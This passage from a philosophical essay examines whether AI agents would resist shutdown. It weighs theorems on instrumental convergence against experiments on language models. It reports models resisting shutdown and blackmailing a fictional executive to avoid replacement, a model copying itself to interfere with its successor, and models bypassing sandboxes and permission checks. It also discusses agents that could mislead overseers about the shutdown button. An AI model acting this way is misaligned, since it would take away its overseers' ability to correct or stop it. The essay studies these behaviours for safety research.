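Thorstad also points out that an agent that respects people's wishes will probably not meet the sixth condition, because it will mind having defied a request. Thornley had considered training agents to dislike interfering with the button, but he doubts that anyone could be confident of the result. An agent could learn not to block the button and still mislead people about whether they need to press it, get another agent to block it, or build a decoy. Its dislike of interfering might also be too weak when the stakes are high. Thorstad replies that we would need to train this particular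 dislike only if the agent didn't already care enough about what people want. They disagree mainly about how likely training is to produce agents that care enough, which we can't determine from the theorem.

### Why a theorem is not a stipulation

Thornley's theorems are true whatever the world is like, so no experiment could refute them. Someone might therefore object that deriving a reason to survive from them is no better than putting survival into the definition of a capable agent.

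No experiment could refute the theorems, but unlike in the definition, survival is not among their assumptions. In these arguments, being rational means things like having consistent preferences, looking ahead and preferring better chances of what one wants. An agent that tries to get itself shut down can meet all of these conditions, but it would be impossible by definition if "rational" included survival. Avoiding shutdown is a conclusion of the theorems, and it holds only for agents with certain preferences.

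A surveyor who measures two sides of an apparently rectangular field as 30 and 40 metres can work out from Pythagoras' theorem that the diagonal should be 50 metres. If she then measures it and gets 52, she knows that the corner isn't square or that one of her measurements is wrong. Someone who defined a "proper field" as one with a 50-metre diagonal would have to measure the diagonal before she could apply the term to a field.

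We can sometimes find out whether an agent meets the premises of a theorem before anyone tries to switch it off. If it meets them all and prefers to stay on, we can predict that it will try to prevent shutdown. If it doesn't try, at least one premise was false, and we can look for the false one. Perhaps the agent thought its replacement would do just as well, minded defying a request, or didn't know about the shutdown button. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind that shuts down when people want it to because it doesn't know they can shut it down and has no way to stop them.

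This reply works only if we can learn what an agent prefers from choices other than what it does about the button, such as which tasks it gives up when it can't finish them all. Otherwise we could choose its preferences afterwards to fit whatever it did, which was also the difficulty with the free energy principle. Omohundro's argument from consistency doesn't help us predict what a particular agent will do about the button. It implies only that a rational agent acts as if it had some utility function, and a robot that obeys every order to shut down acts as if it had one that rewards obedience.

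## For how many goals does self-preservation follow?

Staying on helps an agent achieve some goals and shutting down helps it achieve others, so we need to know how common each kind of goal is. Bostrom gave no figure. Several researchers have since tried to prove more exact results, but they disagree.

### Counting rearranged goals

In 2021 the AI researcher Alexander Turner and four colleagues proved a theorem that compares actions by counting the goals that favour each one. Thorstad sets out a simplified version in order to criticize it.

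Suppose an agent can shut down for good or stay on. If it stays on, it can settle into running a library, a warehouse or a greenhouse. Its goal gives each of these four states a reward, and the agent is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. If the rewards are 10, 5, 3 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them to the four states. In 6 of these, shutdown gets the 10, so shutting down is best. In the other 18, the 10 goes to a state the agent can reach only by staying on, so staying on is best for 75% of these goals.

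Any four different numbers would give the same percentage, so the theorem doesn't depend on which rewards we think are likely. It compares goals within families, each containing every rearrangement of the same rewards. Roughly, if one action leaves open at least as wide a range of futures as another, at least as many rearrangements favour the first. The more states an agent can reach by staying on, the larger the share of goals that favour staying on. With nine such states, the share would be 90%, the threshold Arbital suggested for calling a strategy convergent.

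The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states, that rewards depend only on the state and add up over time, and that the agent always acts optimally. To apply it to shutdown, Turner and colleagues also represent being off as a single state that the agent can't leave. The theorem doesn't require all the rearrangements to be equally likely, but we need something like that assumption to predict what an agent will do from the count. If a designer gives shutdown the 10, the agent will shut down, even though 18 rearrangements favour staying on.

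Thorstad's first objection is that the count depends on how we divide up the possibilities. He replaces the shutdown state with a large set of harmless states called Dreamland, where an agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland has seven states and three remain outside it, the agent prefers to enter Dreamland under 70% of rearrangements. It would be surprising if we could make dangerous AI systems safe just by telling them about such a place. One might naturally reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another. But if that's right, the number of states on each side doesn't tell us what an agent will do, in this count or the original one.

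A defender of the theorem could answer that people build AI systems to change things in the outside world, which an agent can't do from Dreamland. This is a good answer, but it relies on knowing why people build AI systems, and the count was supposed to work without that knowledge.

Thorstad also argues that we learn little about an actual agent from what it would do if its goals were rearranged. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He would rob her if the values he places on these two acts were swapped, but he could not easily have ended up with those values. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, more rearrangements favour a crime, but he is hardly more likely to commit one.

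In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to connect the count to how developers train AI systems. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that leads to the best behaviour in training. Training then doesn't limit the rewards of states the agent never visited, so the counting argument applies whenever the agent meets a new situation. Thorstad finds the equal probabilities implausible, because today's AI systems apply what they have learned to new cases, as people do. A person who has learned not to steal a garden snake won't steal an albino snake just because she has never seen one before. Thorstad does welcome proposals to include more shutdown requests in training, in case systems currently encounter too few.

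### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and supposes that we know nothing about what it wants. He gives every way the world could turn out a random number for how well it would satisfy Sia. Each number has the same expected value and is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it. The numbers are independent, so knowing one doesn't help us predict the others.

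If Sia makes a single choice between two options, such as surviving and not surviving, it is equally likely to prefer either. Any desires that favour the first option can be reversed, so that a world valued at 3 above the average is now valued at 3 below it. The reversed desires favour the second option and are exactly as likely as the original ones.

One critic objected online that one-off choices are irrelevant, because instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position for later. Gallow replied that he had started with the easy cases and then extended his results to sequences of choices.

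He did find some biases there. In general, Sia is biased towards choices that allow more choices later. For example, suppose a game offers Sia a different prize on each of five days. The game ends when Sia takes a prize, and Sia gets the fifth prize if it waits until the last day. If each prize is equally likely to be the one Sia wants most, there is an 80% chance that Sia will wait on the first day.

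Sia is also often biased towards keeping its desires. Suppose it will choose between two prizes tomorrow, but changing its desires today would guarantee that it chose the first. If it keeps its desires, it will get whichever prize it now prefers. Gallow allows that Sia might care about the change itself, so getting the first prize with changed desires counts as a third outcome. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, there is a two-thirds chance that Sia can get the best one by keeping its desires. Gallow therefore accepts that Sia may be unlikely to let people shut it down to change its desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even this part of Bostrom's thesis, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

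However, a bias towards having more choices isn't a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a 1 in 6 chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, Sia is more likely to play, because playing can lead to many more choices. Gallow concludes that we should give no better than even odds that Sia will make choices that promote its survival.

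### Why the two results differ

Turner and Gallow's mathematical results are compatible. If we choose the value of each outcome at random, independently and in the same way, the chance that an agent prefers to stay on depends on what each option leaves open:

| If the agent shuts down | If the agent stays on | Chance that it prefers to stay on |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome | One outcome | 50% |
| One outcome | A choice of three outcomes | 75% |
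| A choice of three outcomes | One outcome | 25% |

Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a state the agent can't leave, so in their model staying on leaves more outcomes possible. Gallow wants to know what Sia will do in any decision it might face, including ones where survival leaves fewer outcomes possible. For instance, an agent might be able to choose its successor if it agrees to shut down, but have to keep doing one fixed task if it doesn't.

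Turner and colleagues also differ from Gallow over what counts as the same outcome. Suppose a library would end up in the same condition whether an agent shut down or stayed on and did nothing. Turner and colleagues' model allows us to treat these as one outcome, but Gallow would treat them as two, because an agent could care about whether it is on. Suppose staying on also gives the agent two other possible outcomes. If shutting down and doing nothing count as one outcome, the agent never has a reason to prefer shutdown to staying on. If they count as two, there are four outcomes in total, and the agent has a 25% chance of liking shutdown best.

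Gallow's conclusion about survival seems stronger than his results support. He shows that random desires don't favour survival in some decisions, but Bostrom's claim was about a wide range of situations, not all of them. To refute it, Gallow would need to show that decisions in which survival leaves more options open are uncommon. He hasn't done this, and he says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions an agent might face. Tarsney also points out that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

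### Tarsney's defence

Tarsney's qualified defence of convergence is probably the best reply to Gallow. He also supposes that we know almost nothing about an agent's goals. He assumes only that the agent prefers some outcomes to others, that we can't rule out any pattern of preferences, and that swapping the values of two outcomes gives a pattern that is just as likely. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes.

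Suppose a town has a 50% chance of building a hospital if an agent shuts down. If the agent stays on, it can raise the chance to as much as 60% or lower it to as little as 40%. It therefore gains by staying on whether it wants the hospital or opposes it.

Tarsney proves that if one option gives an agent with unknown goals everything that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If that option extends the agent's influence in every direction, as in the hospital example, the agent will choose it with probability 1. It will even accept a small enough risk of an outcome it dislikes to get that influence.

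He applies this to survival. An agent that no longer exists has no further influence, so only one set of probabilities is available to it. An agent that survives can get roughly the same probabilities by doing nothing, and it can usually get others as well.

Tarsney acknowledges that this involves some idealization, and the idealization matters when people have ordered a shutdown. If an agent resists the order and then does nothing, the world may still differ from how it would have been had the agent complied. Its operators might panic and disconnect the whole data centre, or stop trusting other AI systems. If so, resisting gives the agent some new possibilities but takes away others, so Tarsney's theorems about having strictly more options don't apply.

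He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations in a way that predicts what an agent with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving a one-third chance of each of the others. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to one half, leaving a one-sixth chance of each of the others. An agent that is easy to please, and likes three of the outcomes equally, will choose the first option, because ruling out the fourth outcome guarantees it one it likes, while the second option gives it only a five-sixths chance. An agent that is hard to please, and likes only one outcome, will choose the second, because it prefers a one-half chance of that outcome to a one-third chance. To predict which option a random agent will choose, we need to know which kind of agent is more common.

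Many real choices about shutdown probably involve trade-offs like this. An agent might have to choose between staying on under close supervision and shutting down after arranging for someone else to finish its work. Tarsney thinks convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning they could bring about almost any outcome they wanted. It may be of little use for predicting the behaviour of agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people face rivals and seeking power is risky.

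### What it takes to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that we can't assess Bostrom's thesis until we answer the more basic question of what it means for an action to promote a goal. This matters because most philosophers think that someone has an instrumental reason to do something if it promotes one of her goals. Opening an umbrella promotes the goal of staying dry if it is raining, but not if the umbrella is full of holes.

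The obvious answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than some alternative would. For Sharadin, the alternative is always another specific action. Emailing the head of the department might promote a job applicant's goal compared with emailing the president of the college, but not compared with emailing the dean. Comparing every action with doing nothing wouldn't work, because an applicant might get the job only if he does nothing. Doing nothing would then promote his goal, even though it can't make success more likely than doing nothing would.

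Sharadin thinks this greatly weakens Bostrom's argument. His main example is gathering resources. Gathering a vast amount rather than nothing would promote almost any goal, but agents will rarely have only those two options. Choosing a vast amount over a moderate one would be more worrying, but it doesn't promote every goal. A person who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

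The same reasoning applies to survival. The program that was putting a library's catalogue in order is more likely to succeed if it stays on until it finishes than if it shuts down immediately, but staying on forever after that doesn't make success any more likely.

Sharadin also considers an account on which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the goal. If the goal is to count every grain of sand, counting another grain promotes it, but gathering resources doesn't, because it doesn't change the count. Merely staying switched on wouldn't promote it either. This account is implausible by itself, because a student who revises for an exam is surely promoting her goal of passing, even though revising doesn't make the world more like one in which she has passed. Sharadin notes that the account's supporters usually combine it with one based on probability.

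His argument about comparisons is better, but it weakens the claim about shutdown less than the claim about resources. When operators are about to switch an agent off, being off is one of the alternatives the agent actually faces. Tarsney's theorems also compare two options directly by expected utility, so they don't need a separate account of what it means to promote a goal.

Bostrom's supporters could also point to open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, which an agent never finishes. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended. He adds that having something is different from pursuing it. For example, he would happily have millions of dollars but would rather not spend his time trying to get them. Similarly, an agent might do better if it survived but worse if it fought to survive. This is true, but it only shows that fighting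 has drawbacks, which the expected-utility argument already takes into account.

### Agents with many goals

An agent may also have other goals that count against resisting, just as Thorstad has goals that count against robbing a bank. He argues that we can't tell whether survival would help an agent's goals overall until we know what those goals are and how much each one matters to the agent.

Suppose an agent assigns 10 points to finishing a timetable and 30 points to respecting a shutdown order. Resisting the order would raise its chance of finishing from 0.2 to 0.9, an expected gain of 7 points, but it would lose the 30. It should therefore shut down. If it assigned only 5 points to respecting the order, resisting would leave it 2 points better off.

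Tarsney's framework partly answers this objection. His agents assign a utility to each final outcome as a whole, so the utility already reflects everything they want to bring about. Having several goals can also strengthen an agent's reason to survive. If shutdown would hinder one of an agent's ten goals and leave the other nine unaffected, the agent has a reason to stay on.

The harder case for Tarsney is an agent that objects to the act of resisting, whatever the outcome. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, we should think it as likely to be attracted to seeking power as averse to it, so the two possibilities roughly cancel out. But we know more about AI systems, because developers try to train them to respect people's wishes. How much difference this makes depends on how well the training works, as in Thorstad's dispute with Thornley.

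Even an agent that wants to survive may not want it very much. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make this point about power by comparing AI systems to countries. A country can seek power without wiping out all its rivals, since it may care at least a little about their people.

### Plans and the agents that choose them

Some writers on AI safety hold that convergence is a fact about the world, not about the psychology of AI systems. They argue that most plans that would achieve something very difficult are dangerous, so the danger comes from the task itself. Turner has since argued against this view, although his own theorem is one of the main arguments for convergence.

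He points out that this differs from the usual thesis of instrumental convergence, which is about what most goals favour. These writers are talking about what most successful plans involve. Turner argues that both claims depend on how an agent chooses what to do. The world determines which plans would work, but not which of them an agent will pick.

Suppose 100 plans would accomplish a task, and 90 of them involve disabling an off switch. An agent that picks one of these plans at random has a 90% chance of disabling the switch. Given the same task and plans, an agent that first rejects those that involve disabling the switch will pick one of the other ten. If all 100 plans involved disabling the switch, the task would be dangerous, but an agent could still refuse to do it.

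Turner uses "psychology" broadly, to include anything that affects which action an AI system takes. The system doesn't have to be a perfect optimizer, and he has proved similar results for some agents that settle for a good enough outcome. But every such result depends on some assumption about how agents turn goals into actions.

Turner's opponents can still make a more modest claim, which he accepts as a reasonable conjecture. If developers train AI systems very hard to succeed, the systems may learn to choose whatever plan is most likely to work, including dangerous ones. This could well be true, but it is a claim about the effects of training, and we would have to test it.

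### What a definition would hide

Gallow considers a definition of power that would make part of the thesis trivially true. If power means being able to pursue one's ends effectively with no downside, then it is useful to have. But birthday candles would never be a disadvantage either if they had no downside, and it doesn't follow that superintelligent machines will collect them. Tarsney replies that his own results are elementary but not tautologies. He defines power by the range of outcomes an agent can influence, and then has to prove that agents with unknown goals will tend to choose it.

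Including survival in the definition of a capable agent would raise the share of capable agents that stay on to 100% simply by excluding the others, as with the systems that passed the programming tests. This would happen both in the library, warehouse and greenhouse example, where the share was 75%, and in Gallow's case, where the odds are even.

Turner and Gallow could then agree that all capable agents preserve themselves and still disagree about whether shutdown usually leaves an agent with fewer options. Thorstad could agree too, and still expect well-trained systems to give more weight to people's wishes than to their own survival. But he could not call those systems capable, even if they outperformed all others at every task people gave them.

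The definition would be particularly unhelpful to an engineer who wants to build a skilled machine that accepts being switched off, because it doesn't count such a machine as intelligent. She needs to know which goals, and which ways of choosing between plans, would lead a machine to accept being switched off.

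## What do tests of AI systems show, and could a definition change the result?

Engineers can test whether skilled AI systems accept being switched off by announcing a shutdown and watching what the systems do. Several research groups have run tests like this on language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text. Many of these models can now also use a computer to carry out tasks.

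### Mathematics problems and a coming shutdown

The test Thorstad considers the most comprehensive is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research. They asked thirteen leading models to solve a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, they told each model that requesting the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when they made clear that it should shut down even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2% when they said the instruction "should take priority over literally any other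 instruction".

The high rates without an instruction to comply are roughly what the expected-utility argument predicts, because a shutdown would stop the models from finishing their task. Thorstad doesn't find these rates surprising, since nobody had given the models any reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt their work. It is more surprising that Grok 4 usually carried on after users had told it not to.

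### Why clearer instructions matter

Google DeepMind researchers Rajamanoharan and Nanda suspected that the models didn't know which of two instructions to follow. In 2025 they built a similar test and ran each version 1,000 times with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter standard than Palisade, counting a model as complying only if it went ahead with the shutdown at once, without trying to save its work first.

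By this standard, Gemini complied 7% of the time with no advance instruction, and 84% of the time when the researchers had told it to allow a shutdown. When they also explained that shutting down took priority over the mathematics, and what the model had to do to comply, compliance rose to 100%. It stayed there when they said they would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one. With the same clearer instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in every one of at least 500 runs.

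The researchers also tried asking for the shutdown only after the model had handed in its answers. All three models then complied every time, even without the clearer instructions.

These results are good evidence that the models had no strong final goal of surviving. A model that valued survival for its own sake would have as much reason to resist after finishing its task as before, and a threat to wipe it should make it resist more. Resistance can also come from trying to follow instructions. Suppose a teacher tells a student not to leave before the end of an exam, and the student keeps writing when the fire alarm rings. If she leaves as soon as the teacher says that alarms take priority, she was probably trying to do as she was told.

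These results don't rule out survival as an instrumental goal. A model might see that staying on would help it finish the mathematics but still give more weight to a clear order, like the agent that accepts losing 7 points on a timetable to avoid losing 30 for defying its operators. If the order is unclear, the model may expect to lose less by carrying on. One of the Palisade experimenters replied that the team had never claimed the models wanted to survive, and that it agreed with Nanda that much of the resistance came from something like a drive to complete tasks.

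*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that Palisade also found models resisted more when told that they would never run again. This may seem to point towards a wish to survive, but a model that cares only about its task could behave the same way, because it could still finish the mathematics if someone restarted it later, but not after a permanent shutdown.

### How far the shutdown results generalize

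Thorstad gives four reasons for doubting that these results tell us much about future systems whose actions would cause a catastrophe.

One objection is that continuing to solve mathematics problems harms nobody, so a model that ignores a shutdown notice during a quiz might still stop if someone warned it of a disaster. This seems right, and it seriously limits what we can learn from the experiment about catastrophic risk.

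He also points out that this was one study of one task, and that most of the resistance came from Grok 4, which already had a reputation for being unusually risky. He thinks we could read most of the results for the other twelve models as evidence against widespread resistance. That reading is fair for the runs in which the researchers told models to comply. But without that instruction, GPT-5 and o3 resisted about as often as Grok 4, and people who give an AI system a task will not always think to mention shutdown.

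His last reason is that Rajamanoharan and Nanda made the resistance disappear by clarifying the instructions. The Palisade experimenter answered that, with so many possible prompts, researchers can always find some that remove a particular behaviour. The experimenter added that the team had found the resistance on about its second attempt, without a long search for a strange case. Rajamanoharan and Nanda agree that their wording might fail in a modified version of the test. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what to expect in situations nobody has tried.

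### Blackmail in a fictional company

Chin describes a June 2025 study in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave sixteen models from several developers an ordinary business task and access to a simulated company's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down later that day and was having an affair. Several models, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

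Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's finding that models from every developer did something harmful in at least some cases when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options and had not seen such behaviour in real use. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone made blackmail less common but did not stop it.

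The results are harder to explain by a conflict between instructions because the researchers also ran a version with no assigned goal. In that version, according to the emails, the replacement model would have exactly the same goals. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail, although an equally good successor should remove an agent's instrumental reason to resist.

Some models wrote that they couldn't verify the claim about the replacement. This fits Omohundro's suggestion that an agent will be surer of its own commitment to a goal than of any other agent's. Others simply asserted that preserving themselves was critical, or reasoned that shutting them down must be bad for the company because they had served it well. Anthropic's researchers suspected several causes, including a desire for self-preservation, poor reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up.

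A model's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its choice, so we can't settle the matter by reading it. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) treat such reasoning cautiously for this reason in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. Their study looked for other kinds of misbehaviour in simulated workplaces, and they warn that they searched for scenarios in which models would fail. They ran each scenario 20 times per model, which they consider enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not enough to rank the models. A model that misbehaves in 10% of runs still has a 12% chance of behaving well in all 20.

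### Stories about machines, and what training changed

A model might also resist shutdown because it is imitating what it has read. Language models learn from text that includes many stories in which a computer tries to avoid being shut down. A model could continue such a story without having worked out that survival would help it achieve anything.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think that something like this happened in the blackmail test. At the time of Claude 4, Anthropic's safety training consisted mostly of conversations, and little of it resembled an AI system acting on its own in an office. They suggest that the model therefore treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved the way it had learned that AI characters behave.

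In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A purely instrumental explanation would not predict this, because the name does not affect whether sabotage would help an agent achieve its goal.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. Although the stories were not about blackmail, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This shows that training on different text can change how a model behaves. It is weaker evidence that the old stories caused the blackmail, because new training can reduce a behavior without addressing its original cause.

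Other experiments measured the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more examples it fell to about 1%.

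Kutasov and colleagues got an equally good result from much less text by using conversations in which a person facing an ethical dilemma asks an AI for advice. The AI in these conversations is under no threat and has nothing to gain. They conclude that teaching a model why some actions are better than others is more effective than only showing it good behaviour.

In *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, Anthropic reports that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has blackmailed anyone in this test, whereas Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. Haiku 4.5's perfect score deserves less weight, because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios much like the test. The same training brought Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but Kutasov and colleagues found that the model still misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the training scenarios.

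The later models' scores are better evidence, since Anthropic did not train them on such scenarios. They support Thorstad's view, which Thornley doubts, that training can make a model care enough about people's wishes to give up a chance to protect itself. But blackmail is only one way of resisting shutdown, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

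### Other evidence from late 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on how the company tested the model, includes evidence from the company's own use of it. In fewer than 0.01% of the responses that Anthropic monitored, the model got around a restriction or started other agents without the usual permission checks. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task in these cases, not pursuing an independent goal. The model wasn't responding to a shutdown, but its behavior fits the view that models often get past obstacles because they are trying to finish a task.

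Evidence from ordinary use is valuable because a model may behave differently when a task looks like a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, more often raised the possibility that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

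Anthropic has also looked for signs of this suspicion inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested was linked to a specific choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, and by Opus 5.5 in 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

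It is hard to guess whether a model that suspects a test will look safer or more dangerous than it is. In the blackmail study, according to Chin, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its reasoning treated the situation as real. If so, tests could make models look safer than they are. But in the shutdown experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of a puzzle it was supposed to solve. This happened in 33% of its failures to comply when it had no advance instruction to allow a shutdown, and in 89% when it had one. Suspicion may have made the model look more resistant to shutdown in that experiment than it would be in real use.

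We also cannot conclude that a model is safe in general just because it passed its tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Reclassifying the models that comply

In all these studies, researchers could measure a model's capabilities without knowing whether it would resist shutdown. Anthropic, for example, tests its models on software engineering, mathematics, scientific reasoning and professional work. A correct proof gets the same score whether or not the model that wrote it would resist shutdown.

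Whether more capable models resist more is therefore open to investigation. In Schlatter and colleagues' test, the three most capable models resisted at very high rates, which might suggest that resistance increases with capability. But Anthropic's later models, which are more capable than Opus 4, did not blackmail anyone in the test where Opus 4 often did.

Tests of a related behaviour also count against a simple trend in which more capable models are harder to control. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. Most of the tasks could not be solved without leaving it. Mythos 5 used something from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, although Mythos 5.2 was the most capable of the three. Any of these results could have come out differently,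 and people who expected the trend had to take them into account.

Suppose someone believes that highly capable models resist shutdown, and then learns that GPT-5 never resisted after users told it to comply. She could say that GPT-5 can't be highly capable, because a highly capable model would act to keep itself running. If she says this about every model that complies, no test result can count against her belief.

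Philosophers call this the "no true Scotsman" move, a name that comes from Antony Flew. In the usual example, a man claims that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge. When he hears about a Scotsman who does, he answers that no true Scotsman would. His original claim was about the people of Scotland, and it was false. The example can't refute his new claim, but only because he now uses "true Scotsman" to exclude anyone who takes sugar, so we learn nothing from it about what people in Scotland eat.

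Someone who had adopted a definition of intelligence that includes survival before seeing any results wouldn't be changing the meaning of a word to save a claim. But compliant models still couldn't count against her claim, and her definition would have strange consequences. o3 resisted shutdown about nine times in ten without an instruction to comply, and about one time in fifty with one. If acting to stay on is part of being capable, a user could make o3 much less capable by adding a sentence to its instructions, even though it would be just as good at mathematics.

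She could avoid this by counting only survival competence, the ability to keep oneself going if one has reason to. This definition is more sensible, but under it a highly capable model could comply with every shutdown request.

Some experiments try to measure something like this ability. Chin describes one from 2024 in which Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems, gave OpenAI's o1 model a strong goal and let it discover that it would soon be replaced. In about 2% of runs, the model tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement. Apollo said its evaluations tested what the model could do, not how inclined it was to do such things in normal use. So even a model that reliably succeeded in such a test might never try to preserve itself outside it.

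Setting aside a model that complies with shutdown is sometimes justified. The decision-theoretic claim concerns agents that know what is about to happen, so a model that shuts down because it failed to notice the warning is not a counterexample. This reply is legitimate because we can check whether the model noticed, for instance by asking it what the warning was or by making the warning more prominent.

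The same goes for the suggestion that a model complied only because it suspected a test. Researchers can look for signs of suspicion and compare runs with and without them. But someone who insists that every compliant model must have suspected a test, even when nobody can find any sign of it, protects her claim in the same way as the man with the porridge. A sceptic who blames unclear instructions for every case of resistance, however clear the instructions were, does the same.

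## What happens to the orthogonality thesis if survival is part of intelligence?

If nothing counts as highly intelligent unless it preserves itself, no highly intelligent agent can have a final goal that requires it to stop existing. The orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, is then false for those goals. Such goals can be ordinary. A space probe might have to burn up in a planet's atmosphere to measure it, and an assistant might want to finish one job and leave nothing running afterwards.

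### An agent that wants to be off by Friday

Suppose an agent's only final goal is to solve a certain problem and be off by midnight on Friday. Until it solves the problem, it has the same kind of reason to stay on as Omohundro's chess robot, so it may resist if someone tries to unplug it on Tuesday. Once it has solved the problem, it has a reason to switch itself off.

Now suppose testers run this agent 100 times. It solves the problem every time and switches itself off by the deadline in 96 runs. In the other four, it can't find a way to switch itself off. A clumsier version also solves the problem every time but switches itself off by the deadline in only 50 runs. A third agent aims to solve the problem and has no deadline. It succeeds in 60 runs and is always still running on Monday.

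Under a goal-achievement definition, an agent's score is how often it achieves its goals. A survival-inclusive definition could combine that score with how often the agent is still running at a set later date, by averaging or multiplying the two.

| Agent | Achieves its goal | Still running on Monday | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilful Friday agent | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Clumsy Friday agent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
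| Agent with no deadline | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Averaging gives both Friday agents 0.50, and improving their skill wouldn't help, because they don't survive any run in which they get what they want. Multiplying is worse, because a Friday agent would score highest by failing exactly half the time. The third agent ranks first under both methods, although it is the only one that ever fails to solve the problem.

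An organism can also survive while becoming less intelligent. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs to stay alive.

One way to keep survival in the definition is to count it only for as long as an agent's goal requires it. The skilful Friday agent would then do well, because it never shuts down before it has the solution. But this rewards survival only when it helps to achieve the goal, and a definition based on goal achievement already does that.

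Or she could say that goals like this are among the exceptions that "more or less" allows for. Bostrom's own exception was a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, and Müller and Cannon also take the phrase to cover paradoxical goals that imply reducing one's intelligence. But the Friday agent's goal doesn't require it to get worse at anything while it is on.

She might also object that it is irrational to want to be off. Bostrom discusses a similar case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on any future Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because by intelligence he means skill at prediction and planning, and both the man and an agent that wants to be off could still be brilliant at those.

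The definition weakens the orthogonality thesis much more if it requires an intelligent agent to value survival for its own sake. A highly intelligent agent then couldn't have final goals that leave out survival, such as wanting only to calculate the digits of pi.

### Convergence from a narrower range of goals

Suppose a researcher finds that travellers to deserts, cities and ski resorts all pack a toothbrush. This is evidence that toothbrushes are useful almost anywhere, unless she interviewed only people who had packed one.

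Instrumental convergence, like her first finding, is interesting because it concerns agents with very different goals. Defining intelligence to include survival excludes agents that have no use for survival before the argument begins, so it is no longer surprising that the remaining agents all seek it.

The definition also makes the instrumental convergence thesis less useful for prediction. Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent will do. We can use the goal its designers succeeded in giving it, the human motives it may have inherited if it began as a detailed copy of a person's brain, or the things almost any goal would give it a reason to do. The third way is valuable because it works even when we know almost nothing about the agent's goals. But if an agent has to keep itself going to count as highly intelligent, we need to know that it will do so before we can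 apply the thesis to it, so we can't use the thesis to predict that it will.

### Building agents that want to shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building agents, similar to the Friday agent, whose only final goal is to be shut down. They treat intelligence as the ability to optimize for a goal, so such an agent could be as intelligent as any other.

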